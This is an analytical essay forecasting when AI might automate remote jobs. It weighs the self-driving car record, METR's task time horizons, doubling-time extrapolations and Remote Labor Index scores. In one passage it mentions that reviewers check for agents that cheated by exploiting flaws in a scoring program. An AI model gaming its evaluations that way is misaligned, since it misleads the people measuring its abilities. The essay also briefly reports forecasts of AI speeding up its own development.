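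A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows what can go wrong without real trials. The software company Epic found it highly accurate in tests on past records, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the problem. A bookkeeping system trained on finished ledgers could fail in the same way, by relying on corrections that a bookkeeper makes only at the end of the month.

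#### Cotra's challenge

The main reply is that general AI systems may be able to learn most of a job outside that job. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed this with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. She suggested that an AI that had practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Her numbers were only an illustration. A firm that produces 1,000 suitable examples a month would need ten months to supply 10,000 and more than 800 years to supply ten million.

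Cotra also questioned whether reliability has to improve one nine at a time. She thought current systems might lack one or two general abilities, especially noticing and correcting their own errors, and that gaining these could solve much of the problem at once. Narayanan accepted that the gap between ability and reliability need not last long, although he thought it probably would. He said it would count against his view if learning carried over well from games to open-ended work, but he had seen no sign that existing models could become reliable just by using more computing power.

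Patel argues that much of the decade spent on self-driving cars went into teaching them to perceive the world and respond sensibly to new situations, and that language models already have a good deal of this ability. Moving them into a new occupation might therefore be like taking Waymo to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still have many gaps.

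Some later evidence favours Cotra. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that there was mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks with little or no help. They were criticising Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. According to the newsletter's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan has since described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

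Practice elsewhere seems most likely to help with skills that are the same everywhere, such as reading a contract or writing a database query. An agent can't learn from it which manager approves exceptions at a particular firm. Lee illustrates this by imagining that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will pay to train AI on such knowledge where it is valuable, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by experiment. In an office, such a system could also read years of old emails if the firm allowed it.

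#### A problem driving didn't have

Driverless taxis needed very little of this local knowledge. A passenger gets in, names a destination and gets out, just as with a human driver, and the rules of the road are nearly the same for everyone. Bookkeeping may vary much more, even between neighbouring firms. Employers also have to reorganise work around AI, while hardly anyone had to change anything to ride in a Waymo.

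Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the use of a technology from its availability. Everyone may be able to open a new program on the day of its release, but people still need time to change their habits and learn its risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Second Thoughts suggests two replies that supporters of short forecasts might give. AI could adapt to the existing job, so that firms would have less to reorganise, or a few bold firms could adopt it early and take customers from the cautious ones. Such competition is plausible in translation or software, but weaker in hospitals and government offices. Cotra herself expects the most conservative employers to determine when the last jobs are automated, so the process could finish slowly even if it starts fast.

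The table compares remote work with a forecast that simply copies driving's duration.

| Feature | Did it slow driving? | Does remote work share it? | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | A lot | Rarely | Shorter |
| Split-second decisions without review | A lot | Only in live work, such as phone calls | Shorter |
| Rare situations | A lot | Yes, but most work can wait for help | Slightly shorter |
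| Limited computing power in the car | Probably somewhat | No | Slightly shorter |
| Cost of a fleet | A lot, especially since 2020 | No, though data centres cost money | Shorter |
| City-by-city permission | Somewhat | Mainly in regulated professions | Slightly shorter |
| Liability | Probably, but hard to separate from danger | Yes where a licensed person must sign | Shorter, except in licensed work |
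| Learning that needs real trials | A lot | Yes, perhaps separately in each firm | Little change |
| Local knowledge and reorganisation | Very little | Yes | Longer |

More rows point to a shorter forecast than to a longer one, but the count is a poor guide because local knowledge and reorganisation could outweigh several other rows, as they did for AT&T's switchboards.

### Does slow driving mean slow AI?

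Brooks draws a much stronger conclusion from driving. He argued in 2019 that an AI system with general human-level ability should be able to drive, so general AI can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Urmson expected self-driving cars to take 30 to 50 years, so by this argument general AI should take at least that long. Brooks considered driving a very low bar, so he thought general AI would probably take far longer, and his own date for it was 2300.

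Brooks's logic is sound for an AI system that can do everything a person can, but remote jobs by definition involve no driving, so a system could do all of them without being able to drive. His argument also relies on Urmson's estimate of how long driverless cars would take to spread, not when AI would be able to drive.

Christiano also replies that driving may be one of the harder tasks to automate. Humans evolved to perceive their surroundings and react quickly, so driving feels easy to us, but it could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people use without effort are often the hardest to build into machines. Christiano notes that the opposite assumption, that perception would be easy and science hard, was fairly common in the mid-20th century.

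Events since then are at least consistent with his reply. In the same month that METR reported AI finishing week-long programming tasks, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Progress in driving can therefore be slow while progress in programming is fast. This doesn't prove that driving is harder, because a car has to succeed far more often than a programming agent to be considered a success.

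### Call centres and software engineering

Call centres are Karpathy's preferred test of office automation. Calls are short and similar, the work is entirely digital, and the agent deals with one customer and one database. The customer hears each answer before anyone can review it, which creates time pressure like that of driving, but milder. Most errors do little harm, though, and the AI can easily transfer the call, which is the equivalent of a car making a safe stop.

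Even here, Karpathy expects gradual change. He imagines AI taking 80% of the calls and passing 20% to people, with each person supervising five AI systems. As a rough illustration, suppose a call centre handles 1,000 calls averaging ten minutes, or 167 hours in total, and the 200 difficult calls average 15 minutes. People spend 50 hours on those. The AI spends 117 hours on the rest, and people spend another 23 hours supervising it. Human time falls to 73 hours, or 44% of the original, even though AI answers 80% of the calls. Karpathy would also wait a year or two before believing any reported cuts, because he expects some companies to rehire people they replaced too soon.

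As in driving, failures in software can do serious harm, sometimes to millions of people, but programmers can test code as often as they like before releasing it. Tests also let AI developers train models on programming without waiting for feedback from customers, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of finished games. That probably helps explain why AI has advanced faster in programming than in other office work. The figures on pull requests and releases suggest that the remaining delay comes more from waiting for human review than from the kind of long search for rare failures that driving required.

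Driving is therefore a fairly good guide to how call centres will handle exceptions, but a poor guide to how quickly programming agents will improve. In both occupations, the first unattended service will probably follow a convincing demonstration sooner than it did in driving. Driving offers little evidence about how long employers will then take to adopt such services.

### How much weight one case deserves

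A forecaster can decide how far to trust the driving record by asking how surprising its delay would be if remote work were going to be automated quickly. In symbols, with "slow" and "fast" referring to remote work:

odds of slow after the evidence = odds before × P(driving's delay if slow) / P(driving's delay if fast)

Suppose a forecaster thinks remote-work automation is equally likely to be slow or fast. If hidden obstacles slow nearly all automation, a long delay in driving was very likely, say 90%. If remote work is going to be automated quickly, the delay was still fairly likely, say 60%, because cars are dangerous, expensive and subject to local permission. The ratio of the two figures is 1.5, which raises the chance of slow automation from 50% to 60%. Someone who overlooked those special features of cars might put the second figure at 10%, in which case the ratio would be 9 and the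 chance would rise to 90%. All these probabilities are invented, but they show how strongly the lesson from driving depends on the second figure.

The failures of Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's self-driving division aren't independent pieces of evidence, because all three faced the same problem on the same kind of roads. Christiano also adjusted his forecast only slightly. In 2023 he still gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have an economic impact comparable to cheap simulations of any human expert. He noted that people who worked on self-driving cars had found his forecasts too optimistic, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. Driving is a reason to take specialists' doubts seriously, but it is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress in a field where many specialists expect faster progress than outsiders do.

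Narayanan named several observations in 2025 that would change his mind, and they would also justify giving driving less weight. One is an AI system that learns, almost entirely in the laboratory, a messy real-world skill such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Another is a general assistant that can reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation. He would be impressed even if an agent were slow and expensive because it checked everything three times, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also consider it strong evidence if AI companies quietly let their systems lead teams and move significant amounts of money. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the company's research, which is some evidence of this, although people still supervise the work.

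Driving would deserve more weight if companies that replaced staff with AI kept having to rehire them, or if insurers refused to cover unsupervised AI work after a few expensive failures. The most useful figure to follow may be how often people have to intervene, which Brooks considers decisive for Waymo's profits. If an AI accounting service needs as much human help with its hundredth client as with its first, each new client is like a new city for a self-driving car, and driving is a good guide. If the help needed per client falls steeply as the service grows, the system is applying what it learned from earlier clients, and the forecast timeline should be shorter.

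## Testing an argument from doubling times

Many short forecasts don't rely on historical comparisons at all. They extend METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the length of a job:

1. The 50% time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every few months.
2. It will keep doubling at about that pace until it reaches a working month or a working year.
3. An AI system with a horizon that long could do remote jobs.
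4. Remote jobs will therefore be automatable by the date on which the trend reaches that length.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's first study as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about that prediction and was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

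Few office assignments take longer than a month, which is a reason to use a month as the threshold, and a year would also cover the time a new employee needs to learn the job. However, METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A bookkeeper who posts 500 entries a month may therefore never do a task longer than a day or two. For such a job, AI's reliability on short tasks matters more than the length of the longest task it can do.

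### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who average about five years' experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, it records four. When it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

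An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ H)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the METR curve used earlier for 99% horizons, rewritten so that β applies to each doubling of task length. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

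These percentages are averages over very different tasks. For example, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

### Where the tasks run out

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31.

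That was not enough to measure the next models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

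METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks with much longer estimated times. The estimate of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this new set. According to Faisal, the horizon on this set doubles every 3.6 months. But most of the human times are now estimates, so METR can measure longer horizons partly because it relies on guesses about how long people would take.

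Doubling times also depend on which years and which tasks the analyst includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its original estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The change lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

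Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. If so, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

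### From 12 hours to a working year

With a steady doubling time D, the wait until the horizon reaches a target length is:

wait = D × log₂(target / current horizon)

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. The slowest rate, one doubling every 207 days, is close to the seven months METR first reported.

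| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 years (January 2027) | 1.8 years (November 2027) |
| 131 days | 1.4 years (June 2027) | 2.6 years (autumn 2028) |
| 207 days | 2.2 years (spring 2028) | 4.2 years (spring 2030) |

The November figures give dates between those in the first two rows. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a month in about April 2027 and a year in about May 2028.

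The starting value matters little. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is twelve times the bottom, but at 131 days per doubling, starting from the bottom instead of the top delays the year-long horizon by only 1.3 years. Using a doubling time of 207 days instead of 89 delays it by 2.4 years. The forecast therefore depends less on whether the horizon is really 12 hours than on whether the doubling time will stay the same and whether a year-long horizon would be enough.

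### How the trend of March 2025 performed

In METR's first study, published in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. The table extends the seven-month doubling trend from there and compares it with METR's later estimates.

| AI system | Released | Seven-month trend | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
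| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.0 hours | About 40 hours | Not reported |

The trend underestimated the horizon every time, and by a growing margin. The evidence for 2025 is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the revised tasks. On the original tasks, the horizons were 2.3 hours for GPT-5 and 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, and both intervals included the trend's value. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, since even the bottom of its very wide interval is well above three hours. METR also said in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to four months during 2024. That rate would have given 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 23 for GPT-6 Astra, which is closer but still too low.

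Forecasters who knew the data well made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that on 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate in case growth was speeding up. Seven weeks later she considered the forecast much too conservative. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the horizon had reached her 80th percentile by September.

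The record therefore supports the claim that horizons on this kind of task double every few months. But it covers less than two years of forecasts, and reaching a year-long horizon would take more than five further doublings from GPT-6 Astra's level. Such rates can also slow. Waymo's ridership doubled every 6.6 months for nearly two years, but at the latest pace in California, another doubling would take about 20 months.

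### Other kinds of work

In 2025, METR examined whether the trend applies outside software by estimating horizons for other fields. It took nine existing benchmarks, found or guessed how long the tasks take people, and worked out which horizon would produce each model's published score.

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
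| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's supervised driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The 2025 horizons are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative. The horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts it 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, computer use would trail software by about two years, which is roughly the lag METR observed. If all the slower remote skills lagged by the same amount, the software trend would give dates about two years too early for them.

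A lower growth rate makes a much larger difference. If a skill started at 12 hours and doubled every 20 months, as Tesla's driving software did, it would take more than 12 years to reach 2,000 hours. Driving isn't remote work, and METR's estimate uses data that Tesla drivers recorded themselves. METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Even so, the Tesla result shows that a field can improve exponentially and take more than a decade to achieve the same increase.

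Nobody knows how many remote skills resemble computer use and how many resemble driving. METR had only one clear example of a field with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in such fields. Benchmarks tend to cover skills that researchers expect AI to learn soon and tasks that a computer can score easily, which developers can also use for training. Management, one of the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, is mostly missing from them. An entire job can be automated only when AI can do every task in it, so the skill AI learns last matters more than the average one.

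### When longer tasks aren't harder

The argument also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR took over its tasks but considered human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. One researcher has observed that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. If so, an AI can have a very long horizon in one activity and no ability at all in another.

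Within METR's own software tasks, length predicts difficulty fairly well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. Some of the rapid growth through that range might therefore have been an illusion, but models had passed it by the end of 2024. Lee gives OpenAI's o1, released that December, a horizon of 40 minutes. Going from there to 12 hours in 14 months means doubling about every 100 days, so the fast recent growth happened in a range where longer tasks are harder.

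The Remote Labor Index contains the work closest to paid remote projects, and the Center for AI Safety found that success on it does not fall as projects get longer. This contradicts the argument's assumption. If success fell with project length at METR's average slope, the odds of failure would rise about elevenfold between 5-hour and 80-hour projects. An agent that passed 30% of the 5-hour projects would pass only 4% of the 80-hour ones, and that difference would be large enough to notice among 240 projects.

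If success doesn't depend on length, there is no project length at which AI succeeds half the time, so the Index has no time horizon to extrapolate. Success probably depends more on the skills a project requires. An agent may fail both a three-hour animation and a 60-hour one because it can't use the animation software, and an agent that learns the software might complete both. Progress on such work could stall while AI lacks a skill or come suddenly when AI acquires it, and METR's doubling time is a poor guide to either.

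METR found similar failures elsewhere. On a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its accuracy fell only modestly when the videos were at least 15 times longer. Price was no better at predicting success on SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

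### Test tasks and real assignments

METR lists three reasons why an AI system with a horizon of eight hours still couldn't automate every job. First, the people METR times have little context, like a new employee or a freelancer, so an "eight-hour" task may take an experienced colleague much less time. Second, nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Third, the tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

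Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a more detailed list from METR's first study. The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have serious consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since an agent that can't do a clean task is unlikely to do the messy version. METR's results are therefore useful for ruling out some early dates for automation.

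The November update measured part of this difference. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR can see progress on such judgement tasks, but it has too few of them to estimate a doubling time.

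OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides better evidence, drawn from the company's own researchers' assignments. It reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring a model's training but only 35% for starting it.

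A logistic curve through each month's two percentages gives a rough horizon for real work. Each group is plotted at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but from a level roughly one-eighteenth of the week reported for GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, it would reach a working month in about May 2029 and a working year in late 2030, around two and a half years later than METR's November figures imply.

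The 80% horizon barely moved. This estimate is less reliable because it lies far below the two-hour tasks in the data and because rounding in the percentages could change it noticeably. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from fuller data. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than estimates derived from METR's trend. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates did.

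Both sets of figures could understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved. Impossible or ambiguous assignments can lower the 80% horizon sharply. If 15% of assignments were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on only 85%, and an excellent but imperfect one could fall below 80% even on very short tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such assignments and still found a large gap. At a doubling time of 131 days, a fixed 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by less than two years. A widening gap would delay it by more, so the growth rate on real work is the figure most worth following.

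### Could growth keep accelerating?

The dates above assume a constant doubling time. One reason to expect it to shrink is that longer projects may require few new skills. An agent that can plan, keep notes and correct its own work for a month might need little more to continue for two. If an AI system eventually matched people on projects of every length, its horizon would be infinite by a definite date, which is impossible on a curve with a constant doubling time.

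AI may also speed up its own development. The Indian Express reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, did not attribute the company's faster progress to faster growth in training compute and saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has said publicly that he now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. But the same article quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Naam mentions an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

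Kokotajlo's group made a well-known attempt to model such growth for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D days, the time needed for N doublings is:

D × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1

If D is 131 days and the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026, it takes 1.9 years instead of 2.6 to reach a horizon of one year. The horizon becomes infinite after 10 × D, or about 3.6 years.

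The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised this model in 2025. He argued that the accelerating curve had little justification, that the model fitted the historical data poorly, and that it makes the horizon infinite within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today. The formula supports the last objection. Starting from one minute instead of 12 hours doesn't change the date of an infinite horizon, and it delays the year-long horizon by only about a year. Under a constant doubling time, the same change would delay the year-long horizon by 3.4 years. Because a 720-fold change in present ability has so little effect, the model's conclusion comes mostly from the assumed 10%.

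The data don't settle the shape of the curve. In its first study, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a definite date. Growth has been faster since then, but that could reflect a single speed-up rather than continual acceleration. If AI progress became about twice as fast in 2025, the doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half and could then stay there. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update is consistent with this, and it is no shorter than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR measured in January. It seems reasonable to give continual acceleration some probability, but not to use it as the central case.

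### Limits on computing power and spending

Growth could also slow. AI companies have improved their models partly by spending several times more on computing power each year, and no company can do that indefinitely. Some recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A company could increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold without adding much to its total training budget when that spending was a small part of the budget, but another tenfold increase will require a much bigger budget once it is a large part.

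An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year, with cheaper chips contributing a factor of 1.4 and higher spending the rest. Suppose also that each doubling of the horizon requires the same multiple of computing power. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 18 months.

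The effect on the forecast depends on when spending stops growing. If it stopped growing at the end of 2027, the horizon would already be close to 500 hours, or about three working months. The two remaining doublings would take three years, so AI would reach a horizon of a working year around the start of 2031 instead of autumn 2028. A slowdown after 2028 would not affect the date.

The assumption that horizons depend only on computing power is too pessimistic if AI systems are now improving the training methods themselves, as METR concluded at Anthropic. It is more accurate if spending produced much of the recent acceleration, as Imas and Garicano's analysis suggests. This disagreement matters more for a forecast than the exact doubling time in 2026. Fitting a logistic curve can't resolve it, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential wherever the ceiling is. The lack of any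 slowing in METR's results so far is weak evidence about 2029.

### When a doubling-time argument deserves trust

A forecaster can check several conditions before extending such a trend. Longer tasks should be clearly harder for AI in the field in question. METR's study left out models for which doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28, and excluded a benchmark if most models fell below that level. The target should be close to task lengths for which people have been timed. A month is about two doublings beyond the latest horizon, but a year is between five and six, and METR had few measured times even for eight-hour tasks. The growth rate should come from the same kind of work as the forecast, and it should stay about the same when the set of tasks changes.

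METR's software trend meets these conditions fairly well for the narrow prediction that, between early 2027 and spring 2028, AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks that are well specified and automatically checkable. OpenAI's data suggest about 2029, with much more uncertainty, for the tasks that researchers at an AI company actually delegate. Unattended programming would come later than either date, because raising the success rate from 50% to 99% takes roughly another six to ten doublings.

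The argument can't yet be used to predict when most other remote jobs will be automated. METR's software tasks and the nine benchmarks include no bookkeeping or customer service, so a forecaster has neither a starting horizon nor a doubling time for them. For jobs whose tasks are messier and harder to check, the software figures give at best the earliest date by which automation could happen. The trend also can't be used to predict how long employers will take to start using a system that works.

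## Building the forecast, with numbers

To forecast when AI will do 90% of remote jobs in place of people, a forecaster has to estimate a doubling time, how much harder the last jobs are than the first, and how long employers will take to switch. The example below combines these estimates with simple arithmetic. Inputs marked "assumed" are only illustrations, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own numbers.

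### From a capability ratio to a transition length

Suppose a single number measures AI's capability and doubles every D months. AI can do 10% of remote work once it reaches the level that the easiest tenth requires, and 90% once only the hardest tenth is still beyond it. If the second level is R times the first:

transition length = D × log₂(R)

| R | Doublings | D = 4 months | D = 7 months | D = 20 months |
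|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 22.1 years |

Four months is close to METR's recent doubling times for software tasks, seven months is its original estimate, and 20 months is its estimate for Tesla's supervised driving. An error in D matters more than an error in R, because multiplying R by ten adds about a year at the fastest pace, while raising D from 4 months to 20 makes every transition five times as long.

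Nobody has measured R, but the earlier figures allow a rough guess. If we assume the hardest jobs involve tasks eight times as long as the easiest ones, that adds 3 doublings. If they also need 99% success instead of 50%, the half-life formula adds about 6. Messier assignments might add another 4, since OpenAI's agents had a horizon on real research tasks about one-eighteenth of the one METR reported. The total is about 13 doublings, or an R of roughly 10,000.

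That guess assumes that longer work is harder for AI, which is doubtful outside programming. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a professional can do quickly but AI still can't do. Current models, meanwhile, finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Measuring AI capability probably requires several numbers that grow at different rates.

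### Why the last skill sets the date

A job becomes automatable only when AI has every skill the job requires. Suppose an accounting job requires three skills (all the figures are assumed). AI's ability to read documents is 3 doublings short of the required level and doubles every 4 months, so it reaches that level in one year. Its ability to operate the accounting software is 6 doublings short and doubles at the same pace, so that takes two years. Its ability to handle odd cases is also 6 doublings short but doubles every 20 months, so that takes ten years. The job therefore becomes automatable in ten years, although the average for the three skills is a little over four, and faster progress on the first two skills wouldn't make it happen sooner.

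If a job needs five skills and AI has an 80% chance of being good enough at each by 2032, the chance that it will be good enough at all five is 33% if the skills are independent. That chance could be as high as 80% if the skills depend on the same underlying advance.

Recent progress has been very uneven. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with Fable 5.1, which came out about two months earlier. The last column shows how much the odds of success grew.

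| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2-fold |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2.3-fold |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6-fold |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, scored against a list of criteria) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2-fold |

Just over two more improvements of the same size would take the Index to 90%, but AA-Briefcase would need nearly eight. The comparison is rough because Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and a share of criteria met is not quite a success rate. It still suggests that a forecaster who follows only the fastest-moving test will predict the automation of whole jobs too early.

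One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the new model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. That standard leaves out dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### A curve through the Remote Labor Index

Another way to estimate the transition is to fit a logistic curve, on which the log odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), rise by the same amount every month, to measured results. The best score on the Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, which took the log odds from −3.66 to −1.67. They rose by 1.99 in about eight months, or 0.249 a month.

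A share of 50% has log odds of 0, and a share of 90% has log odds of 2.20. From July 2026, the curve takes 6.7 months to reach 50%, in early 2027, and 15.6 months to reach 90%, in late October 2027. The move from 10% to 90% takes about 18 months.

Sampling error alone makes these dates much less certain than they look, because the first score is based on only 6 successful projects. The 95% interval for the monthly rise in log odds is about 0.14 to 0.36, treating the two scores as independent samples. If July's score is exactly right, a rise within that interval would bring the curve to 90% between about June 2027 and November 2028.

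Better conditions for the agents probably account for some of the rise. For example, the spending limit was originally $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but it was $150 for Fable 5. If we assume Fable 5 would have scored only 10% under the old conditions, the underlying rise is 0.18 a month, and the curve reaches 90% in about April 2028.

The most serious weakness is that two points can't test the shape of a curve. A logistic curve that levels off at 60% passes through the same two scores. For November 2026, it predicts 30% and the ordinary curve predicts 34%, a difference too small to detect with 240 projects. For the end of 2027, they predict 58% and 94%.

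Later gains may be harder. According to Scale Labs, when the Index came out, 36% of failed projects had incomplete deliverables and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Better tools and a second agent that checks the files could fix many of those failures quickly. The most common problem, at 46%, was amateurish work, which is probably harder to fix.

### The scores of November 2026

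Other models have since beaten Fable 5's record of 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the leaderboard as of 10 November. Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

The curve had predicted 34% for that date, which was too low. The actual score of 41.3% is consistent with 99 successes out of 240, with a 95% interval of 35% to 48%. Leaked answers can't explain much of the rise, because only ten of the projects are public and passing all ten would add 4 points. A new curve fitted to scores from October 2025 to November 2026 reaches 50% around the end of 2026 and 90% in about August 2027.

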